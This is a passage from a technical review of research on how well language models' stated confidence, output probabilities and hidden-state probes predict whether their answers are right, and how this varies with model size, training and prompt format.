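The largest or most capable model scores clearly higher than the smallest only in Gemma 3 and GPT-5.4. Most of the models made so few errors that gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 are within the noise. The figure for GPT-oss-120B is especially uncertain because it covers only the third of the model's answers that came with a usable number. Cacioli had earlier concluded from the two GPT-oss models that the training recipe matters more than scale, but has withdrawn that conclusion because it relied on GPT-oss-120B's default values.

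Differences between model families and between generations are larger. Gemma-3-27B scored 0.565, while GPT-oss-20B scored 0.793 with a similar total parameter count. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.771 with only slightly more parameters than Gemma-3-27B.

A model's AUROC can rise without the model getting better at assigning low confidence to its errors. Cacioli found that Gemma-4-31B correctly answered 83% of the 321 questions that Gemma-3-27B had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. On the rest, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than Gemma-3-27B's, and on questions that only the newer model got wrong, its confidence averaged 90.8. Most of its improvement therefore came from correctly answering questions that the older model had confidently got wrong.

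Claude Opus improved in a different way between versions 4.1 and 4.5, when its AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. The newer model corrected only 35% of the older one's confident errors, but its confidence on the rest was 7.9 points lower. Comparisons of model sizes could also mix corrected errors with lower confidence on the remaining ones, and AUROC alone cannot separate the two.

Extreme saturation seems to be less common among the larger and commercial models. Cacioli applied the screen to the atlas, counting confidence of 90 or above as high. All four Gemma 3 models failed, one Gemini result was borderline, and the other 28 models passed. But a model can pass by stating confidence below 90 on just over 5% of its errors, so passing is weak evidence that its stated confidence is useful.

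Cacioli's other papers give no simple trend either. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites the atlas work's conclusion that monitoring quality can vary separately from accuracy and scale, but gives no figures. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), where models chose to keep or withdraw their answers, one measure of monitoring fell with size in Qwen, rose in GPT-5.4 and stayed flat in Gemma. The models made choices rather than stating numbers, and Cacioli later corrected a scoring error in follow-up analyses of the battery, so the trends are tentative.

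Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, also compared OpenAI models in a small study. Nazzal wrote 45 fictional cases in which a patient's symptoms suggested Alzheimer-type decline, suggested depression, or did not clearly suggest either. Each model was given every case in three prompt formats, and each time it chose a diagnosis and stated its confidence. Excluding the unclear cases left 108 answers per model.

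| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | 0 | Undefined |

Nazzal concluded that newer or stronger models do not necessarily rank their answers better. But an AUROC of 0.786 based on four errors is uncertain by roughly 0.2 either way, so the order of the top three models could be due to chance. Errors on different versions of the same case are also unlikely to be independent. The gap between gpt-5 and gpt-5-nano is large enough to take more seriously, and gpt-5, the more capable model, did better.

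In the same study, gpt-5.5 made no errors, but its average confidence was 78.6%, which gives an ECE of 0.214. The less accurate gpt-4.1-nano had a lower ECE of 0.151. If stated confidence stays near a fixed number, calibration improves with capability until accuracy reaches that number, then worsens.

### Changing the format

Comparisons between sizes would be easier to interpret if each model had one level of confidence that any reasonable prompt could elicit. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this with five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. They elicited confidence in three formats:

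- **Number:** an integer from 0 to 100.
- **Label:** one of five levels, from "certain" to "no idea".
- **Answer or pass:** one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one, and zero for passing.

Ghosh and colleagues decided in advance that the formats should have rank correlations of at least 0.60 if they measured the same thing. The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and the choice to answer, and 0.247 between labels and the choice to answer.

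Part of the reason is that the numbers hardly varied. Of 15,000 numerical responses, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. But the models' choices also contradicted those numbers. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

points, which is positive whenever p is above 2/3. A model that was really 90% confident should never pass, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had written at least 90.

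The labels also show that confidence can have low calibration error and still rank answers poorly. Ghosh and colleagues converted the labels to probabilities, recalibrated them, and compared them on 842 questions with how often ten sampled answers agreed. The labels had the lower ECE, 0.037 compared with 0.070 for agreement. But they also had a lower S, 0.032 compared with 0.064. S is the term in the earlier Brier score formula that is higher when confidence better separates likely successes from likely failures. The recalibrated labels mostly stayed close to the average success rate, which kept ECE low but did little to identify the right answers.

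The range of the scale also affects how informative a model's stated confidence is. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) varied the top of the scale from 5 to 100 and measured how much of the information behind a model's answers its confidence captured. Every model did better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale from 0 to 100, where models tend to write the same few round numbers.

The format used to ask for confidence can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Cacioli's trivia study replaced the numerical scale with ten verbal categories for the same seven models, several that had answered 59% to 76% of the questions correctly got fewer than 5% right. Smaller models may also have more trouble following a format. Shen got a usable confidence from Llama-3.2-1B in only 72% of cases, compared with over 99% for the other ten models. A difference between model sizes under one prompt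 may therefore partly reflect how well each model handles that prompt.

### Whether size or training is the limit

Fine-tuning models of different sizes in the same way can help separate the two explanations. If size limits what a model can express about its own knowledge, larger models should still do better after this fine-tuning. If larger models just learned to express it better in their original training, the gap should shrink.

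In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five small post-trained models on trivia. Each model answered each question and, in a separate prompt, wrote Yes or No when asked whether it knew the answer. To train a model, the researchers made many copies with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the model's weights towards those of the higher-scoring copies. A right answer with Yes earned two points, any answer with No earned one, and a wrong answer with Yes earned none. A model could not gain by answering wrongly on purpose, because a right answer never earned less than a wrong one.

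Park and colleagues measured how well the written Yes or No separated right from wrong answers with

d′ = z(share of right answers with Yes) − z(share of wrong answers with Yes)

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A d′ of zero means that Yes was equally common for right and wrong answers. If confidence followed normal distributions with equal spread for both, AUROC would be Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function itself. The table uses this formula to put d′ on a familiar scale.

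| Model | Accuracy before, after | d′ before, after | Implied AUROC before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43%, 42% | 0.20, 0.93 | 0.56, 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36%, 51% | 0.29, 1.02 | 0.58, 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50%, 61% | 0.64, 0.94 | 0.67, 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54%, 56% | 0.20, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47%, 56% | 0.04, 0.92 | 0.51, 0.74 |

Before fine-tuning, d′ rose with model size in Qwen2.5. After fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter model. Park and colleagues also measured AUROC directly for the three Qwen models and got about 0.75 at every size. They calculated AUROC from the probabilities of the Yes and No tokens, so it is closer to P(True) than to a written percentage, but d′, which is based on the models' stated words, converged as well.

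The improvement extended to facts about fictional events. Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-1.5B a set of these facts, then gave it the same training on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although that training did not include them.

Three commercial models, tested without this training, had d′ values of 0.68 (Gemini 3 Flash), 0.94 (GPT-5.2) and 0.95 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The fine-tuned small models matched the best of these values but answered far fewer questions correctly. The commercial models may still be better at detecting their own errors, because they made fewer errors, probably on harder questions.

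The same problem applies to the three Qwen models. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model made fewer errors than the smaller ones, and if those errors were harder to detect, it could be better at judging its answers despite having the same AUROC. The shared AUROC of 0.75 could also be the limit of this training method, and a different method might raise it more in larger models. Fine-tuning also changed the whole model, so it may have created new information about what the model knows as well as teaching the model to express information it already had.

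Even so, the results suggest that how a model is trained limits its verbalized confidence more than its size does between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Cacioli's results for Gemma-3-4B support this, since a quite different method also raised the model's AUROC from near chance to about 0.77. AUROC was 0.2 higher for Gemma-4-31B than for Gemma-3-27B, which is nearly the same size, although much of that gain came from better answers. The question remains open for larger models because Park and colleagues fine-tuned none above 7 billion parameters. A stronger test would give the same confidence training to a family that extends to 70 billion parameters or more, and have every model judge a shared set of answers as well as its own.

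## Internal and expressed signals on the same questions

The fairest way to compare internal and expressed signals is to measure both in the same models on the same questions. Villuri and colleagues did this with logic problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Other researchers have compared output probabilities with stated confidence at several model sizes, or studied the gap between internal and expressed signals at a single size.

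### One logic test, four readouts

The test uses 30 patterns of proof, each written out in 20 subject areas. A model reads the premises and a candidate conclusion, then says in one word whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 candidates are valid. The other half are invalid, and each differs from a valid conclusion by a single edit, usually a reversed negation.

Villuri and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe to 29 of the 30 patterns and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every pattern had been tested. They compared the probe with the logit margin (YES minus NO) and with two kinds of answer. The forced-choice answer is whichever of the two words has the higher logit. The free-form answer is a reply the model writes itself, which counts as wrong if it contains neither word.

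| Readout | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Logit margin (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Forced choice (accuracy) | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| Free-form answer (accuracy) | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |

When half the conclusions are valid, the accuracy of a forced choice equals its AUROC, so the first three rows share a scale.

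Some of the probe's signal has little to do with logic. On the 0.6B model, a probe given the conclusion without its premises still had an AUROC of 0.817, presumably because reversing a negation often makes a sentence implausible. For edits that only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the premises mattered much more. AUROC was 0.915 with them and 0.592 without them.

### A threshold in the wrong place

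The smallest model always answered YES because its margins were on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues corrected this by counting an answer as YES only if its margin m exceeded a single threshold τ. They chose τ on 29 patterns and applied it to the thirtieth, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting τ to the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

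No threshold could have done much better. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best possible accuracy is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For an AUROC of 0.887 this gives 80%. The model's answers therefore fell short of the probe for two separate reasons. The misplaced threshold cost about 31 percentage points of accuracy, and the margin's poorer ranking accounts for the rest of the gap to the probe, which classified 90% correctly.

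Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect as the correction. The average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, accuracy rose to 82%, and the order of the margins stayed largely the same (rank correlation 0.79). Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90%, higher than any threshold on the original margin could achieve.

The threshold also explains much of the models' sensitivity to prompts. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. But in one version of the prompt that replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03. It ranked nearly every pair backwards, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

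The base version of the 0.6B model already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so post-training did not create the offset. The base 4B model's average margin was close to zero.

The 8B model's lower free-form score has a different cause, which is failure to follow the answer format. In 113 of its 1,200 replies, it wrote neither YES nor NO. Of the other replies, 93.7% were right, and reading the margin with a fitted threshold gave 94.2% accuracy, so the drop from 4B to 8B is not evidence of worse judgment.

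### What "the same rate" means

Two signals improve at the same rate if their errors shrink by the same factor whenever model size grows. Suppose that both errors follow power laws, with E₁ = A₁ · N^(−α₁) for the probe and E₂ = A₂ · N^(−α₂) for the expressed signal. Their ratio is then

E₂ / E₁ = (A₂ / A₁) · N^(α₁ − α₂)

which stays constant only if the two slopes are equal. A falling ratio means that the expressed signal is catching up. The next table applies this to the logic test, taking error as 1 minus AUROC or accuracy.

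| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe error | 0.036 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Margin error | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| Margin error ÷ probe error | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Forced-choice error ÷ probe error | 13.9 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Free-form error ÷ probe error | 13.9 | 6.2 | 13.8 |

From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the probe's error falls by a factor of 3.3 and the margin's by a factor of 5.7. The forced choice also improves faster than the probe. The free-form answer catches up with the probe at 4B, but at 8B its error is as large relative to the probe's as it was at 0.6B.

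The margin catches up with the probe because the margin's direction improves. This direction separated valid from invalid conclusions only 75% as well as the probe's in the 0.6B model, but equally well in the 4B model.

The ratios are uncertain because the errors are small. The 95% interval for the probe's lead in AUROC is 0.057 to 0.096 at 0.6B and 0.000 to 0.019 at 8B. If the probe's error is held at its measured value, these intervals correspond to ratios of 2.6 to 3.7 for the smallest model and 1.0 to 2.7 for the largest. Nearly all the change happens between the first two sizes, so the data cannot show whether either error follows a power law.

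Villuri and colleagues probed the answer token in the 0.6B model but the last prompt token in the two larger ones, so part of the change in the probe's error could come from the different token position. All the problems were synthetic and in English, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters.

The gap also depends on the task. In a second test, the 0.6B model read a list of moves on a grid and judged a claim about the final position. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the claim alone did not reveal whether it was true. On paths of two or three moves, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587. On longer paths both were close to chance, at 0.581 and 0.538, probably because the model could not work out the answer.

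### Output probability and stated confidence in two sizes

Unlike the logic test, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) asked models to state their confidence. It tested Qwen2-VL, a family of models that answer questions about images. Each model had to identify the food in 100 photographs by choosing from four options, and was given every photograph in its original form and in 18 degraded versions, such as blurred or darkened ones. Ferdous compared each model's stated confidence with the average probability it had assigned to the tokens of its answer. Ferdous calls the second signal internal, but it comes from the model's output probabilities and not from a probe.

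The three models differ in precision as well as size. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory.

| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Difference in AUROC | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Stated-confidence error ÷ token-probability error | 9 | 2 | 16 |

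Only the two 4-bit columns isolate the effect of model size. From the smaller model to the larger, the error of token probability falls tenfold, from 0.20 to 0.02, while the error of stated confidence falls by only a fifth. Ferdous concluded that the gap between the two measures widens with size.

Some of that widening may come from quantization. Going from 16 to 4 bits cut the small model's AUROC for token probability from 0.95 to 0.80, and the study has no 16-bit version of the 7B model to show whether its AUROC fell as much. If quantization affects larger models less, the jump from 0.80 to 0.98 overstates the effect of size.

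Comparing the 16-bit small model with the larger one gives a different result, though these models differ in precision as well as size. The difference in AUROC shrinks from 0.39 to 0.29, but the error ratio grows from about 9 to 16, so whether the gap narrows or widens depends on the measure.

The measurements are also rough. The 7B model made only about six or seven errors per set of 100 images, and the 4-bit 2B model gave a usable confidence number for just 64% of its answers.

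### Do the two signals agree with each other?

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger set of models, 16 base and 14 post-trained, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Most had 3 to 14 billion parameters. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 10. The correlation across questions between this stated confidence and the probability the model gave to its chosen option averaged only 0.135.

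The correlation tended to rise with size in base models but stayed flat or fell in post-trained models. Zhang and colleagues published these trends only as charts. In a regression across all the models that held accuracy, model family and the spread of the scores fixed, each additional billion parameters was associated with a correlation about 0.011 higher (95% interval 0.004 to 0.018). Size had no clear effect on the distance between the two signals.

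The trends partly reflect how much each signal varies. Small base models mostly stated a confidence of 8 or 10, and larger ones used more of the scale. In larger post-trained models, the option probabilities were so often close to 1 that they varied little. Their correlation with stated confidence can therefore fall even if stated confidence gets no worse.

More generally, correlation between two signals does not show how well either one predicts correctness. If they are related only because both track correctness, then

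r = r₁ · r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are each signal's correlation with correctness. Correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 would give 0.12, close to the average that Zhang and colleagues measured. Stated confidence could be a modest predictor of correctness without drawing on the option probabilities at all.

Training and prompting can matter as much as model size. The average correlation was 0.340 in Qwen2.5 and 0.218 in the newer Qwen3. In a test on three models, opening the prompt with praise raised stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered its correlation with option probability from 0.27 to 0.13.

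### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Stated confidence may lag because models represent it separately from accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and fitted a linear probe to predict the share that were right. They fitted a second probe to predict the confidence a model stated when asked only for its confidence. On new questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy and 85% of the variation in its stated confidence. But the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

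Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, so the two probes were almost as unrelated as random directions. Perpendicular weights can still give correlated scores if the hidden states vary along both directions together, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of directions. Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left at least 96% of the confidence probe's explanatory power. The strongest correlation they found between combinations of the two sets was 0.40, so the signals are largely separate but not fully independent.

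The relationship between the accuracy and confidence directions changed with the prompt. For this test, the researchers found the directions by subtracting average hidden states instead of fitting probes, which can give different results. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the cosine between the directions rose to 0.26. When it asked for both a confidence level and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar think reasoning about the problem interferes with the confidence signal. But their prompt asked for the confidence number first, and they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction alone seems to have been enough to change the directions.

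They then used the accuracy probe to correct stated confidence. For each question, they shifted the hidden states along the confidence direction by the amount expected to make the model state the probe's estimate. On a set of mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. The models could evidently state better-calibrated confidence with this outside intervention. Because the experiment tested only one size per family, it cannot show whether the two directions are closer together in larger models.

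### When the gap is only calibration

In some models, stated confidence ranks answers as well as a probe does but is less well calibrated. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Their probe summarised how features of the hidden state varied together across many tokens, so it is not strictly linear. It had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. The probe and the stated probabilities had almost identical AUROCs, at 0.756 and 0.758. Forecasts that the model gave a probability of about 0.93 came true 70% of the time. Rescaling the stated probabilities could correct much of this miscalibration without access to hidden states.

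The same study also included two general-purpose models of different sizes, GLM-4.7-Flash and the larger GLM-4.5-Air.

| | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC: probe, stated confidence | 0.768, 0.669 | 0.783, 0.691 |
| ECE: probe, stated confidence | 0.054, 0.287 | 0.102, 0.255 |
| Stated-confidence error ÷ probe error | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Some of the reasoning that the probes read already contained the answer or its probability, so the equal ratios may not show that the two signals improved at the same rate. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055 for the smaller model, with an interval that included zero, and 0.110 for the larger one. The two models also come from different generations and had different types of probe, so they are weak evidence for any trend.

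Training can narrow the gap between a probe and scores that use no hidden states, even when model size is fixed. On competition mathematics, a probe on the original Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.894, while the best score that used no hidden states had an AUROC of 0.752. After training that rewarded both correct answers and calibrated confidence, these rose to 0.929 and 0.865, and the error ratio fell from 2.3 to 1.9.

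### Teaching a model to state what a probe reads

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained models to state the probe's estimate themselves. They worked with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, in four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe on trivia questions to the hidden state between a model's reasoning and its answer.
2. Sample many answers to the training questions and score each one with the probe.
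3. Replace the confidence number in each response with the probe's score, leaving the answer unchanged.
4. Fine-tune the base version of the same model on the edited responses.

The finished model states its confidence in ordinary text, so users don't need access to its hidden states. The table compares the finished model with the original model on new trivia questions and three other sets of factual questions.

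| | Qwen3-14B: before, after | Ministral-3-8B: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, trivia | 0.178, 0.024 | 0.247, 0.029 |
| AUROC, trivia | 0.825, 0.928 | 0.669, 0.887 |
| ECE, other questions | 0.542, 0.113 | 0.634, 0.140 |
| AUROC, other questions | 0.715, 0.783 | 0.636, 0.783 |

On the other questions, the larger model's AUROC was 0.08 higher than the smaller model's before training, and training removed that difference. The two models come from different families, so the initial difference may have had little to do with size.

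The result depended on the new numbers, since fine-tuning on responses that kept the original confidence left ECE on the other questions at 0.522. Xi and colleagues also tried replacing the probe's score with the share of sampled answers that were right. These labels estimated accuracy more closely on the training questions, but the Qwen model trained on them had an ECE of 0.227, twice that of the probe-trained one. The researchers think the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information already in the hidden state.

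The trained model inherits the probe's limits. The probe mainly detects which questions a model can answer. Among answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. In a multiple-choice test, when Qwen gave the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe gave that answer an average score of 0.67. Neither the probe nor the trained model could detect such consistent errors.

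### Does a gap mean hidden knowledge?

Probes usually outperform a model's own statements, as they did in the tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Some researchers conclude that models encode more information than their statements express, while others argue that most of the difference comes from poor calibration or from clues that are visible without a probe.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that earlier studies had often probed the wrong token. In a long reply, the truth signal is strongest at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table compares the AUROC of a linear probe at those tokens with that of the best versions of two output-based scores. The pronoun task tests whether a model works out who a pronoun refers to without relying on gender stereotypes.

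| | Mistral-7B: trivia, pronouns, mathematics | Llama-3-8B: trivia, pronouns, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at the answer | 0.85, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.83, 0.93, 0.95 |
| Best score from token logits or probabilities | 0.75, 0.59, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.61, 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.63, 0.62 |

The probes' lead ranges from 0.04 on trivia to more than 0.3 on pronouns. Orgad and colleagues also report cases in which a model encodes the right answer but consistently generates a wrong one. The AUROCs in the table pool different questions, so part of the signal may reflect question difficulty. On trivia, a probe at the end of the question, before the model had generated an answer, scored 0.76 and 0.77. The probes also transferred poorly between tasks that need different skills, which suggests that they do not read a single, general truth signal.

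Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, removed the influence of difficulty by comparing answers within each question. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher:

K = (number of pairs ranked correctly) / (number of pairs)

If a question has 3 right and 5 wrong candidate answers, there are 15 right-wrong pairs, and ranking 12 of them correctly gives a K of 0.8. By their definition, hidden knowledge exists if a score based on hidden states gives a higher average K than every score based on output probabilities.

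Researchers tested three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who someone's spouse is or who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the right answer if it was missing. K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, for a linear probe than for the best output-based score. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

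A misplaced threshold cannot explain this result, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked. The output-based scores included P(True), which ranks answers in the same order as the margin between True and False, so the probe must have used information that this margin does not capture.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined individual disagreements between probes and the direct answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On general yes-or-no questions, GPT-J's direct answers were right 61.8% of the time and the probe's 62.5%. On science questions, the figures were 84.1% and 88.6%. In most disagreements, either the model or the probe was unsure. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions, and the probe was rarely confident in the right answer when the model was confident in the wrong one.

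Each method also succeeded on questions where the other was unsure. Averaging their probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy on science questions to 90.5%, so the direct answers contained some information that the probe missed. This result does not fit a simple picture in which the hidden state holds the truth and the output distorts it.

The exception was CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where confident contradictions were common. GPT-J's direct answers were right only 50.4% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the probe. Accuracy that close to 50% could mean the model gave nearly the same answer every time, as Qwen3-0.6B did on the logic test, so a misplaced threshold may account for some of the gap.

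Liu and colleagues also point out that the comparison favours the probe, which learns from many labelled examples while the model answers without any. After they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its direct answers were 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the probe on science questions and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7 points more accurate on the yes-or-no questions. The same objection applies to *Inside-Out*, where the probe had about 2,000 labelled training questions and P(True) had none.

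Villuri and colleagues raise a further objection, based on a version of their logic test in which models wrote the conclusions themselves. A classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the probes did. For the 4B model, under a strict definition of correctness, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 on new material, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot. Four simple measures of the problem's difficulty also predicted correctness better than any probe applied before the model answered.

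They also found that labels can be misleading. When they judged correctness by matching keywords, the label depended partly on how the answer looked, so a probe could succeed by detecting those surface features. This false signal persisted even in tests on new material.

These objections are strongest for free-form writing, where errors often show in the text. They are weaker against *Inside-Out*, because a wrong name for someone's spouse usually looks no different from the right one. The probe's advantage over the margin also seems to depend on the task. On the logic test, the advantage was only 0.01 AUROC for the two larger models, perhaps because the prompt contained everything needed for the verdict. Recalling an obscure fact may leave traces in the hidden state that are too weak to affect the output.

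The hidden-knowledge studies provide little evidence about how the gap changes with size. *Cognitive Dissonance* tests a smaller and a larger model from different families, so the wider gap in GPT-J on CREAK could have causes other than size. In *Inside-Out*, the relative gap was 57% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and 14% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. Such a large difference between models of almost the same size could easily hide a size effect in any comparison across families.
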